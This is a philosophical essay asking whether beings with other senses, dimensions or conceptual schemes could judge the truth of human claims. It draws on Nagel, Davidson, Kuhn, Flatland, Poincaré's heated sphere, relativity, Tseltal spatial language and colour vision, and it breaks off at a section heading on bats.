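# Judging Claims from Another Frame: Whether Beings with Different Senses or Concepts Could Assess What Humans Believe

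## What it takes to judge a claim from outside

A host tells a visitor with no sense of sight that two ripe tomatoes are the same colour, and asks whether this is true. The visitor can weigh the tomatoes, smell them and, with suitable instruments, measure the light that comes off their skins. Could the visitor then judge the claim? This is one case of a broader philosophical question about whether a being that perceives or classifies the world differently from humans could tell which human claims are true.

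The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) traces one version of the question to John Locke, who thought that people born blind could never truly understand colour. Another version dates from 1962, when the philosophers of science Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn each claimed that a change of theory can alter the meanings of words like "mass" or "element" so much that nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Two papers from 1974 still shape the discussion. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that some facts lie beyond the reach of human concepts. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody could ever be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

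### The terms

A *frame* is the senses, standpoint and concepts through which a being perceives and describes the world. The *perceptual frame* is the part that depends on what the being can sense and from where. Host and visitor have different perceptual frames even if they agree about everything on the table. A *conceptual scheme* is the system of categories with which a being sorts and describes things. Davidson, who ultimately thinks the notion makes no good sense, identifies a scheme with a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so French and English speakers share one scheme if each can translate what the other says.

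In the plain sense, an *assessor* is a being that judges a claim made in a frame other than its own, and only tries to find out whether the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* surveys some relativists for whom the assessor's own standards also help determine whether the claim is true.

The *truth condition* of a claim is what would have to be the case for the claim to be true. The truth condition of the host's remark is less obvious than it looks, because "the same colour" might refer to the light that the two skins reflect or to how the tomatoes look to someone with human eyes. It matters a good deal which of these the host meant.

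### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Understanding a claim is different from judging whether it is true. According to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, to understand a proposition is to know what is the case if it is true, so one can understand it without knowing whether it is true. For example, anyone who hears that the number of tomatoes in Spain is odd understands the claim but has no idea whether it is true.

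Translating a claim means finding an equivalent sentence in another language. Someone can understand a claim without being able to translate it, or translate it without understanding it. Kuhn distinguished translation from understanding in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), partly to answer objections from Davidson and Hilary Putnam, according to Melogno (2020). A historian can work out what an old chemical text means by learning to use its vocabulary as its writers did, yet find that no modern English sentence is equivalent. A clerk with a good dictionary can translate a sentence about soil chemistry from Finnish into Turkish without understanding either version.

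Whether the host had good reason for the claim is a separate question. The host may have looked at the tomatoes in daylight or just guessed, and a guess can be right. A careful customer can also have excellent reason for a false belief if the grocer's lamp is red. To judge the host's reasons, the visitor needs to know how human eyes work and when they fail, which a sightless scientist could study. That knowledge doesn't by itself settle whether these two tomatoes match.

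An assessor often has to do several of these jobs at once. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail by and admires the "handsome yawl". (Both boats have two masts and differ in the position of the smaller one.) If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson finds it more plausible that he uses "yawl" a little differently than that he has mistaken one boat for the other. An assessor who skips the question of meaning will mark as false a claim that the speaker never made. If the instruments show a slight difference between the tomatoes, the visitor must likewise decide whether the host is wrong or "the same colour" allows for slight differences.

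### The sceptical argument

The case against the visitor, and against any assessor with a very different frame, goes like this:

1. To judge whether a claim is true, an assessor must grasp its truth condition.
2. To grasp the truth condition, the assessor must have the claim's concepts.
3. A being of a sufficiently different frame lacks those concepts.
4. So such a being cannot judge the claim.

Premise 1 looks hard to deny, since it is difficult to check whether a condition holds without knowing what the condition is, except perhaps by relying on someone else's word. Premise 2 also has support in the *Tractatus*, where Wittgenstein holds that we understand a proposition by understanding its parts, and that someone must explain the meanings of the simple words to us. A visitor who cannot understand "colour" would therefore seem unable to understand claims that use the word.

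The best-known example for premise 3 is Nagel's Martian scientist, who has no understanding of visual perception. Nagel's point is that the Martian could understand rainbows, lightning and clouds as physical phenomena, even though it could never understand the human concepts of them. Humans identify these things from a visual point of view, but the things themselves exist independently of that point of view, and other beings can learn about them in other ways.

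This supports premise 3 and weakens premise 2. The Martian lacks the human concept of lightning but can still, it seems, find out whether lightning struck the barn. A defender of the argument could reply that the Martian grasps a different truth condition, one about electrical discharge, which merely happens to hold whenever the human one does. But this reply weakens premise 1. If checking for an electrical discharge settles whether the human claim is true, then an assessor can judge the claim by checking a matching condition, without grasping the claim's own truth condition. So the argument requires truth conditions that are fine-grained enough to require the speaker's own concepts, but coarse enough that nobody could judge the claim by checking something else. It is doubtful that claims about lightning have truth conditions that meet both requirements.

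Nagel holds that facts about experience, such as what it is like to be a human or a bat, embody a particular point of view, and that only a being similar enough to take up that point of view can form a conception of them. If the host meant that the tomatoes give the same visual experience, the visitor can't treat the experience as just a way of learning about the tomatoes, because the claim is about the experience itself. Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, which BonJour retells, illustrates both readings of the host's claim. Mary lives in a black-and-white environment and learns everything that the physical sciences can teach about human functioning, including colour vision. When she leaves and looks at ripe tomatoes, Jackson suggests, she learns what it is like to see something red. Even if he is right, it seems that Mary, given good instruments, could have told before her release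 which tomatoes would match for people outside. She lacked acquaintance with the look, but she may not have needed it to judge whether the tomatoes were the "same" or "different".

People born blind come close to the visitor's position. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) examines how they reason about colour. Blind participants less often knew the usual colour of a particular thing, such as a banana, but they understood, much as sighted participants did, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Barratt reports, in a digest of the study for the British Psychological Society, that their inferences extended to objects new to them. A person born blind who was told about the two tomatoes could sensibly answer "very probably".

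But that judgement is about tomatoes in general and doesn't check this pair. The knowledge behind it almost certainly came through language, from a lifetime among sighted speakers, which a visitor from elsewhere would not have had. That knowledge also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a comparison in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. Still, the studies undermine the quick inference from a missing sense to a missing concept. Having a concept partly means drawing the right inferences with it, and people born blind draw many of the right ones about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a joint review of research on abstract concepts, notes that they can tell that red is closer to orange than to green. Premise 2 doesn't specify how much of a concept an assessor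 must have. Premise 3 is false of blind people if inferences are enough, but if recognition by sight is required, premise 2 looks too strong.

### The opposite worry

Suppose the visitor gives a correct verdict on the tomatoes for good reasons. Someone could object that the frames were never very different, since the visitor must have picked out the same two objects and compared them in a respect that lines up with human colour. Davidson makes the general point against people who hold that reality is relative to a conceptual scheme. Their dominant metaphor is differing points of view, and he suspects a paradox in it. Different points of view make sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them, but such a system counts against any claim that the views are dramatically incomparable. Together, this objection and the sceptical argument can make judging a claim from outside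 seem impossible, because any assessor would be either too foreign to judge or not outside at all.

The dilemma works only if frames differ completely or not at all. Nagel allows that beings can differ by any degree and that understanding can be partial. He mentions blind people who detect nearby objects from the echoes of vocal clicks or the taps of a cane, and who might therefore be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like. Differences can also be local. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, even in Kuhn's work translation fails between limited groups of terms that people define by one another, while the rest of the two languages may correspond well enough. Davidson agrees that local failures of translation are clear, because the successful translation around them makes them intelligible. A visitor could share counting,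 physical objects and the idea of sameness with the host and lack only hue, which would make the visitor an outsider only about colour. The argument therefore depends heavily on the phrase "sufficiently different" in premise 3, and the sceptic needs to explain how different is sufficient.

### The verdicts open to an assessor

"True" and "false" don't exhaust what an assessor might reasonably conclude. There are at least five possibilities.

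- True: the visitor measures the light from both tomatoes, finds no difference that a human eye could register, and agrees with the host.
- False: the measurements show that one of the tomatoes is plainly orange, and the host had spoken before switching on the light.
- True only within limits the speaker did not know of: a man with undiagnosed red-green colour blindness says that a red pencil and a brown one match, as they do for eyes like his.
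- Without counterpart in the assessor's terms: a physician in the year 1600 hears that a patient's blood is Rh-negative.
- True but sorted by categories the assessor finds pointless: the visitor accepts that tomatoes, rubies and fire engines are all red, and can't think why anyone would want a class with those members.

According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, the condition affects around 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European origin, and red and brown are among the pairs that they confuse. The man with the pencils reported a real match, so it would be unhelpful just to tell him that he is wrong. He didn't know that the match depends on the kind of eye, so he left that out. Relativists often say, similarly, that claims in a whole subject, such as morality, have a hidden relation to some parameter. Once someone fills in the parameter for the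 pencils, the man, his sighted friends and the sightless visitor can all accept the completed claim ("these match for eyes of this kind").

The physician can't state the claim, which is different from judging it false, and an assessor who confuses the two will make bad mistakes. The Stanford entry on relativism distinguishes a strong thesis, that the same belief may be true in one framework and false in another, from a weak thesis, that a belief may be true in one framework and unavailable in another. The physician's case supports only the weak thesis, because nothing in the medicine of 1600 makes the claim about the blood false, but its vocabulary can't express it. Kuhn thought such cases were frequent. W. V. Quine had argued that many rival translations of a language would fit all the evidence about its speakers' behaviour, and Kuhn replied that often there is no translation at all. Even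 then, the physician could come to understand the claim by learning the new vocabulary, as medical students do.

It can be hard to tell whether an assessor has no counterpart to a human category or just finds the category pointless. A fair test is whether the assessor can specify the category in its own terms, even at length. If it can specify which mixtures of light count as red, it has the category but no use for it. Something like this happens among humans. *Haptic Compensation* describes an experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups. Finding a category useless is a judgement about how to sort things, and it does not make claims that use the category false.

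### From them to humans, and from humans to them

The sceptical argument isn't specific to humans. If the visitor's and host's frames are very different, premise 3 also applies to the host when the visitor starts to talk. Their abilities may still be unequal, because one party might have all of the other's concepts and many more. Davidson sets this possibility aside when he says that he will neglect asymmetries in translation.

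Nagel argues that intelligent bats or Martians might be unable to form a conception of human experience because of how their minds are built. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, and humans know this. By the same reasoning, humans should not conclude that bats have no specific experience just because nobody can describe it. Whether an assessor can find a counterpart for a claim depends on the assessor as much as on the claim.

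McGinn, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, thinks the human side of the problem is more fundamental. He can think of alien anatomies, senses and beliefs without sharing them, but he can think of alien concepts only by using concepts he already has. He infers that the idea of an alien conceptual scheme has no meaning for him. Nagel would resist this inference. He argues that transfinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them, and that humans can recognise that there are facts they cannot state or comprehend. Nagel seems to be right, at least about whether alien concepts could exist. A person needs only the general notion of a concept to say that a stranger has one they lack, and they can have that notion without having every concept. But McGinn is right that this yields very little, because it doesn't help anyone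 judge a particular belief the stranger holds.

Premise 3 is that a sufficiently different being lacks the claim's concepts. The cases that test it involve observers in other spaces or with other senses, languages that nobody could translate or that work unlike any human one, an interpreter who knows everything, and comparisons of AI systems' world-models with human categories. Premise 2 is that grasping a truth condition requires the claim's own concepts. Two descriptions that count the same things differently challenge it, as does the question of whose concepts determine what an AI system believes. Testimony about what one cannot perceive tests premise 1.

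## Observers in other spaces and in relative motion

For some pairs of frames, an exact rule converts a description in one into a description in the other. We can use such a rule to work out whether an outsider could check each claim, and so how different from us a being must be before it lacks the concepts a claim needs.

### A solid visitor to a flat world

Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884) is set in a world that is a flat plane. The narrator, a Square, lives among other flat figures in a house whose walls are lines. A sphere from three-dimensional space passes through the plane and talks to him, but he sees only the slice of it that lies in the plane, which is a circle.

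If the sphere has radius R and its centre is at a distance d from the plane, the radius r of the circle is given by

r² = R² − d²

A sphere of radius 5 whose centre is 3 above the plane therefore appears as a circle of radius 4, because 25 − 9 = 16. As the sphere rises further, the circle shrinks to a point and vanishes. (Abbott's own sphere is thirteen inches across at its widest.)

The sphere looks down on the whole plane at once, insides included, so he is well placed to judge what Flatlanders believe.

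| Flatland claim | The sphere's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A square with three-inch sides covers nine square inches. | True | He gets the same area. |
| The Square's four sons are in their rooms. | True | He saw each of them from above. |
| The stranger got in through a gap in the house. | False | He crossed no wall or roof. |
| Space has only two dimensions. | False | He came from outside the plane. |
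| Nothing leaves a closed room without crossing a wall. | True only within the plane | He can lift things out. |
| The stranger is a circle. | True of the slice, false of the stranger | He is a stack of infinitely many circles. |

To prove the fifth verdict, the sphere takes a tablet of accounts out of a cupboard the Square has locked, without moving the doors. Like the colour-blind man with the pencils, the Square left out a condition because he didn't know about it. Once he adds "by anything that moves only in the plane" to his claim, he and the sphere can agree.

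The Square could understand that condition without picturing the direction it involves. The sphere can't show him that direction. When the Square challenges the sphere to measure his "height" or point in its direction, the sphere admits to himself that he can do neither. But *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms*, an 1876 essay by the physicist and physiologist Helmholtz, explains that the number of dimensions of a space is the number of measurements needed to fix the position of a point. The Square fixes positions with two numbers, and he could add a third that is always 0 in Flatland.

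Suppose a closed room has a circular wall of radius 2 around the point (0, 0, 0). An object starts at that point and moves to (0, 0, 1), then (3, 0, 1), then (3, 0, 0). It ends up outside the room without touching the wall, because every point of the wall has 0 as its third number and the object passes over it at 1. The Square can check each step by arithmetic.

Helmholtz thought that beings on a surface could not "represent" a third dimension, meaning that they could not imagine the series of sense impressions they would have there. He compared them to people born blind, who cannot represent colours but can still receive a general description of them. The Square needs only a general description to judge the claim about closed rooms. He lacks the sphere's full concept of "up", but he can grasp enough of it to see why his old rule failed.

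The slicing rule is much easier to apply from solid to slice than from slice to solid. The size and height of the sphere determine the circle, but a circle of radius 4 might be a slice of a sphere of radius 5 whose centre is 3 above or below the plane. It might also be the middle of a sphere of radius 4, a slice of a cylinder, or a flat disc. The visitor can therefore check the Square's claims about the slice, but the Square can't check the visitor's claims about the solid from the slice.

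The Square can do better by watching for a while. If a sphere of radius 5 rises by one unit per second, starting with its centre in the plane, the squares of the circle's successive radii are 25, 24, 21, 16, 9 and 0. They fall by 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, as the formula predicts for a sphere rising at a steady speed. But a sinking sphere would produce the same numbers, and so might a flat disc shrinking in this way. The Square in the novel concludes only that the circle made himself smaller. The theft of the tablet is better evidence, because a disc could not get into a locked cupboard by shrinking. How far the Square should then trust the sphere about things he can't check is a question about testimony.

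A visitor with an extra dimension can still be wrong about some things. In a dream, the Square visits Lineland, whose people live on a single line and see each other as points. He tells the King how many men and women he saw dancing on the King's left and right. The King confirms the numbers and sexes but doesn't understand "left" and "right". The Square also assumes that the King can never meet his wives, because other people block the line between them, but he doesn't know that Linelanders marry by voice, over thousands of miles. Every man has a voice at each end of his body, and the King's wives worked out that he is 6.457 inches long from the delay between the two. The Square hadn't noticed that there were two voices, but he could have found the same length by looking at the King from the side.

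### Curvature measured from inside

The Square needs a visitor to show him that his world is part of something larger. Helmholtz describes beings who could discover an important fact about their world by themselves, though they live on the surface of a solid body and perceive nothing outside it. Their straight lines are what Helmholtz calls "straightest lines", the paths of a thread stretched tight along the surface. On a sphere, these are arcs of great circles, such as the equator. An outsider who calls the equator curved does not necessarily contradict a surface-dweller who calls it straight.

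Consider a triangle with one corner at the north pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. It covers one eighth of the sphere, and all three of its angles are right angles, so they add up to 270 degrees instead of 180. In general, if a triangle covers a fraction f of the sphere's surface,

sum of angles = 180° + 720° × f

The inhabitants can confirm the outsider's claim that their world is curved by measuring angles, without leaving the surface or imagining a third dimension.

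Inhabitants of a sphere would need large triangles or very good instruments to detect its curvature. On a sphere the size of the Earth, the angles of a triangle with sides of 100 kilometres add up to only about 0.006 degrees more than 180. Inhabitants who had surveyed nothing bigger than a field would report that the sum is always 180 degrees. An outsider should tell them that this is very nearly true of triangles that size but wrong as a claim about all triangles. On an egg-shaped body, inhabitants could even tell roughly where they were by measuring circles, since Helmholtz notes that circles of equal radius would have a longer circumference near the blunt end than near the sharp end.

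An outsider would still see some things that the inhabitants of a surface could not detect. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss showed that bending a surface without stretching it leaves its measure of curvature unchanged. If someone rolls a flat sheet into a cylinder, the angles of triangles on it still add up to 180 degrees. The outsider can see that the sheet is bent, but the inhabitants could not discover this through any local survey. A traveller who walked straight ahead and arrived back home might suspect it, however. Inhabitants can check a claim about the shape of their world only if its truth affects something they can measure within that world.

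### A finite world that its inhabitants call infinite

The mathematician Henri Poincaré imagined a world whose inhabitants could agree with outsiders about the result of every measurement and still seem to contradict them. The world is the inside of a sphere of radius R, and the temperature at a distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r², so it is hottest at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the boundary. All bodies, including those of the inhabitants, take on the temperature of a new place immediately and shrink in proportion as they cool. Light bends to match the shrinking, so nothing looks distorted to the inhabitants.

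Suppose that R is 100 metres and that a ruler is one metre long at the centre. According to the outsider, the same ruler is only 19 centimetres long at a distance of 90 metres. The number of ruler lengths between the centre and a point r metres away is approximately

N = 50 × ln((100 + r) / (100 − r))

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to about 55 at 50 metres, 147 at 90 metres, 265 at 99 metres and 380 at 99.9 metres, and it grows without limit as r approaches 100. The inhabitants' steps shrink along with their rulers, so they can never walk to the boundary. They say that their world is infinite, and the outsider says that it is 200 metres across. They would also find that the angles of large triangles add up to less than 180 degrees, as in the geometry that Nikolai Lobachevsky published in 1829.

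Part of this disagreement is only apparent. Both sides can accept that no number of the inhabitants' rulers laid end to end would reach the boundary, but that a hundred rulers that did not shrink would. Both could accept that if "infinite" means that nothing lies outside, the inhabitants are wrong, because the outsider has been outside. They would still disagree about which rulers keep their length.

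Poincaré was a conventionalist about geometry. To say that rods in two different places have the same length, one has to assume something about what happens to a rod as it moves between them, and measuring with more rods can't test that assumption. He therefore thought that choosing between geometries is like choosing between metres and fathoms, in that one may be more convenient but neither is truer.

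A realist could reply that, in the story, the cold shrinks the rulers and the inhabitants are wrong because they don't know it. But that is the outsider's version. The inhabitants could say that their own rulers stay the same and the outsider's ruler grows as it approaches the boundary. Helmholtz makes a similar point about the people we see in a convex mirror. As a man moves away from the mirror, measuring the distance with a ruler, his image shrinks, but so does the image's ruler, and both count the same number of centimetres. If the two could talk, Helmholtz did not see how either could convince the other that he had the undistorted view. He doubted that the question would even have a meaning unless they brought in mechanics.

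Mechanics gives the realist a better argument. Helmholtz points out that in the mirror, a force-free body would move in a straight line but at a speed that depended on its position. Something similar would happen in the heated world if free bodies moved at a constant speed by the outsider's measure. A stone thrown from the centre at one metre per second would reach the boundary after 100 seconds. Measured with the inhabitants' rulers, it would keep accelerating and cover an infinite distance in that time, which would be a good reason to suspect the rulers. Differences between materials would be another clue. Poincaré's story requires all bodies to shrink equally, but if brass shrank less than wood, two rulers that matched at the centre would differ in length further out.

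The conventionalist can still say that space is infinite, and that one force speeds up stones and another stretches brass. Helmholtz agreed that people could consistently describe our own space as the space behind a convex mirror if they changed the whole system of mechanics to fit. Observations therefore test geometry and mechanics together, and the realist and the conventionalist disagree about whether the simplicity of one combination is evidence that it is true or just a reason to use it. The realist seems to have the better case if stones and brass don't behave as the inhabitants' account predicts, because a single fact about temperature would explain several otherwise unrelated oddities. But if every rod, stone and ray of light fits the inhabitants' account as well as the outsider's, it is hard to see what would make the inhabitants' claim false, other than the outsider's preference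 for his own ruler.

### Two observers in relative motion

Observers who move relative to each other also disagree about lengths and times, but in their case the translation loses nothing. Suppose that two lamps are 4 light-seconds apart, a light-second being the distance that light travels in one second. Ann is at rest relative to the lamps, and by her measurements they flash at the same time. Ben is travelling at 0.6 of the speed of light in the direction that leads from the first lamp to the second. In the special theory of relativity, the rule that links their measurements is the Lorentz transformation:

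x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(t − vx)

Here x and t are the distance and time from the first flash to the second as Ann measures them, and x′ and t′ are the same quantities as Ben measures them. v is Ben's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and γ is 1/√(1 − v²), which is 1.25 in this case. Ann's values are x = 4 and t = 0, so Ben's are x′ = 5 and t′ = −3. For Ben, the flashes are 5 light-seconds apart, and the second lamp flashed 3 seconds before the first.

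Neither has made a mistake. Ben can check Ann's report by applying the rule in reverse. For the distance he gets 1.25 × (5 − 0.6 × 3) = 4, and for the time 1.25 × (−3 + 0.6 × 5) = 0, as Ann said. Each pair of values for Ben corresponds to exactly one pair for Ann, whereas many solids can produce the same slice in Flatland. Ann and Ben can therefore each verify the other's report from their own measurements and their relative speed. "The lamps flashed at the same time" is true for observers at rest relative to the lamps, but it would be false to say that the flashes were simultaneous for everyone.

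An invariant is a quantity or fact that stays the same in every frame. In this example, the square of the distance minus the square of the time, which physicists call the squared interval, is an invariant. It is 4² − 0² = 16 for Ann and 5² − 3² = 16 for Ben. Ann and Ben also agree that both lamps flashed, and on what a clock attached to each lamp showed when it flashed. All observers agree on the order of two events if light could have travelled from one to the other, so they never disagree about whether a cause came before its effect. A fact could be independent of how observers move and still depend on what kind of perceivers they are, so being invariant may not be enough to make it objective.

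Davidson's demand for a common coordinate system seems slightly too strong here, because Ann and Ben each have their own coordinates and a rule for converting them into the other's, and neither set is privileged. Davidson could fairly answer that an exact rule is the best possible evidence that two views are comparable. Ann and Ben do share the concepts of distance, time and speed.

### "Left of" and "north of"

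Human languages are a case where the rule is simple but the concepts may differ. Bohnemeyer and Levinson, in *Framing Whorf*, distinguish three ways to describe where something is. A relative description projects the viewer's left, right, front and back onto another object, as in "the ball is left of the tree". A geocentric (or absolute) description uses directions fixed by the environment, as in "north of the tree". An intrinsic description uses the parts of an object, as in "at the front of the house". For nearby things, speakers of English, Dutch and Japanese use relative and intrinsic descriptions. Many other peoples use intrinsic and geocentric descriptions but not relative ones. *Spatial description in Guugu Yimithirr* (1997), on an Australian language, notes that many languages require speakers to refer to fixed directions.

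The most studied example is Tseltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico. According to *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (1996), at least 15,000 people in Tenejapa speak the local dialect. The land there slopes down from south to north, and people use "uphill" for south and "downhill" for north even on flat ground. A single term covers both east and west. *'Left' and 'right' in Tenejapa* reports that Tenejapans have terms for the left and right hands but don't use them to divide up the space around them.

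In compass terms, "left of" means a quarter turn anticlockwise from the direction the speaker is facing. If the speaker faces east, "the cup is left of the teapot" becomes "the cup is north of the teapot". If the speaker faces south, it becomes "east of". Translating in either direction requires knowing which way the viewer faces. Translation into Tseltal can also lose information. If an English speaker is facing north, "left of" and "right of" both become "across the slope", unless the translator adds a landmark.

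A Tenejapan who knows which way an English speaker is facing can work out whether the cup is left of the teapot. Researchers disagree about whether she would naturally think of the table in terms of left and right.

Brown and Levinson (1993), in *Linguistic and Non Linguistic Coding of Spatial Arrays*, asked Tenejapan and Dutch participants to memorise a row of three toy animals on a table. The participants then turned round to face a second table and set the animals up "in the same way as before". If the animals had been facing north, to the participant's right, the participant could now make them face north or right, but not both. Most Tenejapans preserved the compass direction, and most Dutch participants preserved left and right. Pederson, Danziger and colleagues (1998), in *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization*, extended the comparison to more languages and found that people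 tended to solve the task in a way that matched how they spoke.

This correlation doesn't show that language is the cause. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, pointed out that the Tenejapans had done the task outdoors on their hill, near a large house, while the Dutch had done it in a laboratory. So they tested only English-speaking students in Pennsylvania and varied the surroundings. Ten students did the task in a bare room with the blinds down, and nearly all preserved left and right. Ten others did it with the blinds up and a view of the university library, and twenty did it outdoors. In these two conditions, about half preserved the compass direction. The difference from the blinds-down group was statistically significant for the outdoor group (p = 0.035) and just short of the usual threshold for the blinds-up group (p = 0.056).

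Li and Gleitman then put a toy pair of kissing ducks on both tables. Twenty students always saw the ducks on the right and behaved like the Dutch. Another twenty always saw them at the south end and behaved like the Tenejapans (p = 0.003). Li and Gleitman concluded that landmarks, rather than language, may explain which solution people choose.

Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, replied that language does affect spatial reasoning. The duck experiment doesn't show that English speakers easily switch to compass directions. The ducks were at the south end of both tables, so a student could get the "north" answer without thinking about north, just by remembering that the animals' noses pointed away from the ducks. The results with the blinds and outdoors are harder to dismiss, though the groups were small.

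In 2011, Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tseltal speakers tasks that had only one correct answer. In one, as Bohnemeyer and Levinson describe it, participants saw a card with two coloured dots and carried it in a closed box to another table, turning round on the way. They then had to pick the matching card. Some turned the box with them, and others kept it lined up with the room. Those who turned the box did slightly better, which suggests that Tseltal speakers can reason well from their own bodies. Bohnemeyer and Levinson object that participants didn't need the concept "left of", because they could just remember which dot was near which hand, and Tseltal has words for that. They add that being able to use a strategy is different from preferring it, and that the preference in Tenejapa is robust.

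Li, Gleitman and their colleagues also suggested that "make it the same" is ambiguous, and that people use their community's usual way of talking to guess what the experimenter wants. Bohnemeyer and Levinson think it very unlikely that anyone would ask whether "the same" meant left-to-right or north-to-south. Yet 70% of the students in Li and Gleitman's landmark-rich conditions did ask for clarification, compared with 20% in the bare room. So at least some people notice the ambiguity, and a difference in how people resolve it doesn't by itself show that they differ in what they can think. Against this, Bohnemeyer and Levinson cite a study by Daniel Haun and colleagues comparing Dutch speakers with speakers of Hai||om, a Namibian language that favours geocentric descriptions. The Hai||om speakers relied even more heavily on compass directions when they had to remember eight objects instead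 of three. Attempts to train each group in the other's system failed.

The result that would help the sceptic most comes from an older experiment by Levinson and Brown, also described by Bohnemeyer and Levinson, that tested whether people could tell figures from their mirror images. Dutch participants did so reliably, but 13 of 16 Tenejapans continued to accept the mirror image as a match even after explicit instruction and training. If those 13 couldn't see the difference, they seem to have lacked a concept rather than had an unusual preference. But they may have seen it and thought it too trivial to count. The sample was also small, and the two groups probably differed in schooling as well as language. Even someone who failed the test could check the English speaker's claim about the cup by standing where the speaker stood and seeing whether the cup was on the side of her left hand.

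## Observers with other senses

The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who wrote around AD 200, considered whether animals with different bodies perceive the same things differently. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he points out that pressing the side of an eyeball makes things look long and narrow. He infers that goats and cats, which have narrow pupils, probably don't see shapes as people do. An animal covered in shell or feathers, he adds, can hardly feel a surface as one with bare skin does. Sextus thinks humans can report how things appear to them but can't judge that their own impressions are the accurate ones, because they are a party to the dispute.

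Voltaire's story *Micromégas* (1752) is more hopeful. Its hero, a giant from a planet of Sirius, has nearly a thousand senses, and his companion from Saturn has 72. On Earth they question a ship full of philosophers, who agree that the Moon is about 60 Earth radii away and that air weighs about 900 times less than the same volume of water. When asked what the soul is, the philosophers all give different answers. The visitors' extra senses give them no reason to doubt the human claims about distance and weight. They never ask what colour the Moon is, which would have been a harder test.

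### Two lights that match

Suppose light comes in only four bands, so four numbers, one for the strength of each band, describe any light. Suppose also that human eyes have three kinds of receptor, each of which adds up the light in two neighbouring bands. A visitor has the same three kinds of receptor and a fourth that responds only to band 1.

| Receptor | Light A (3, 2, 3, 2) | Light B (2, 3, 2, 3) |
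|---|---|---|
| Human and visitor (1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Human and visitor (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Human and visitor (0, 0, 1, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Visitor only (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |

The host says that the two lights are the same colour, and the visitor sees that they differ. Real eyes can differ in this way too. Most people have three kinds of cone cell, and two physically different lights look the same to them if both have the same effect on all three kinds. This is why a screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light. Many birds have a fourth kind of cone that responds to violet or ultraviolet.

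The visitor can work out the whole light from its four readings. For light A, band 1 is 3, so band 2 is 5 − 3 = 2, band 3 is 5 − 2 = 3 and band 4 is 5 − 3 = 2. The visitor can therefore predict every match that humans will make. The host can't see the difference between A and B, but she can check that it exists with a filter that blocks band 1. Her receptors then give 2, 5 and 5 for light A, and 3, 5 and 5 for light B.

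Different receptors don't always make one observer better than another, because each may miss a difference that the other sees. A second visitor might have the receptors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). This visitor can also tell A from B, which the host cannot. But the lights (2, 2, 3, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 3) both give it readings of 2, 2 and 5, while the host gets 4, 5 and 5 from the first and 4, 4 and 5 from the second.

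### Is the host wrong about the colours?

Some philosophers hold that colours are physical properties, such as the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. On a strict version of this view, things that reflect light differently have different colours. If A and B come from two pieces of cloth under the same lamp, the host is wrong to call them the same colour. Most people who have ever said that two things match in colour are wrong too, since few pairs of objects reflect light in exactly the same way.

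Alex Byrne and David Hilbert avoid this result in *Color Realism and Color Science* (2003). They identify each colour with a type of reflectance, and one type can include surfaces that reflect light differently but look the same to humans. On this view, the host is right, and the visitor is sorting the cloths into narrower types that are just as real.

Jonathan Cohen argues in *The Red and the Real* (2009) that colours are relations between objects, perceivers and viewing conditions. On his view, the cloths are the same colour for the host and different colours for the visitor, so the two don't contradict each other. He argues mainly that perceivers vary and nobody has a good way to pick out the one who sees the true colours. For example, people with normal vision disagree about which light is pure green, with no hint of blue or yellow, and choose wavelengths from about 490 to 520 nanometres.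 Byrne and Hilbert reply that one of these people could be right even if nobody can find out who.

Cohen's view might seem to make it too hard to be wrong about colour. The man who matched a red pencil with a brown one would be right about their colours for him, yet he would probably accept his friends' correction. Cohen can answer that when people talk about colour, they usually mean the colours things have for normal human eyes, and that the man was wrong about those.

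Whether Cohen or Byrne and Hilbert are right, the visitor can test the host's claim by calculating whether the two cloths affect human receptors equally. The answer would differ only on the strict physical view, and the host probably did not mean anything so strict. She might still find the visitor's warning useful if she is buying curtains to match a sofa, because cloths that match under the shop's lamps can clash in daylight.

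The claim "The garden is silent" may be true if it means that a human could hear nothing there, but false if it means that there are no sound waves. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 vibrations per second, and many bats call at higher frequencies. A visitor with no hearing could use a microphone to check either claim. The visitor could also confirm that one note is an octave above another by measuring 880 vibrations per second for the first and 440 for the second.

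The outsider can sometimes correct the host's claims about touch. On a cold morning, the host says that an iron railing is colder than a wooden bench. The outsider, which can't feel heat, puts a thermometer on each and finds that both are at 5°C. The host is wrong about the temperature, but the difference she feels is real, because iron draws heat from her hand faster than wood does.

### What it is like to be a bat

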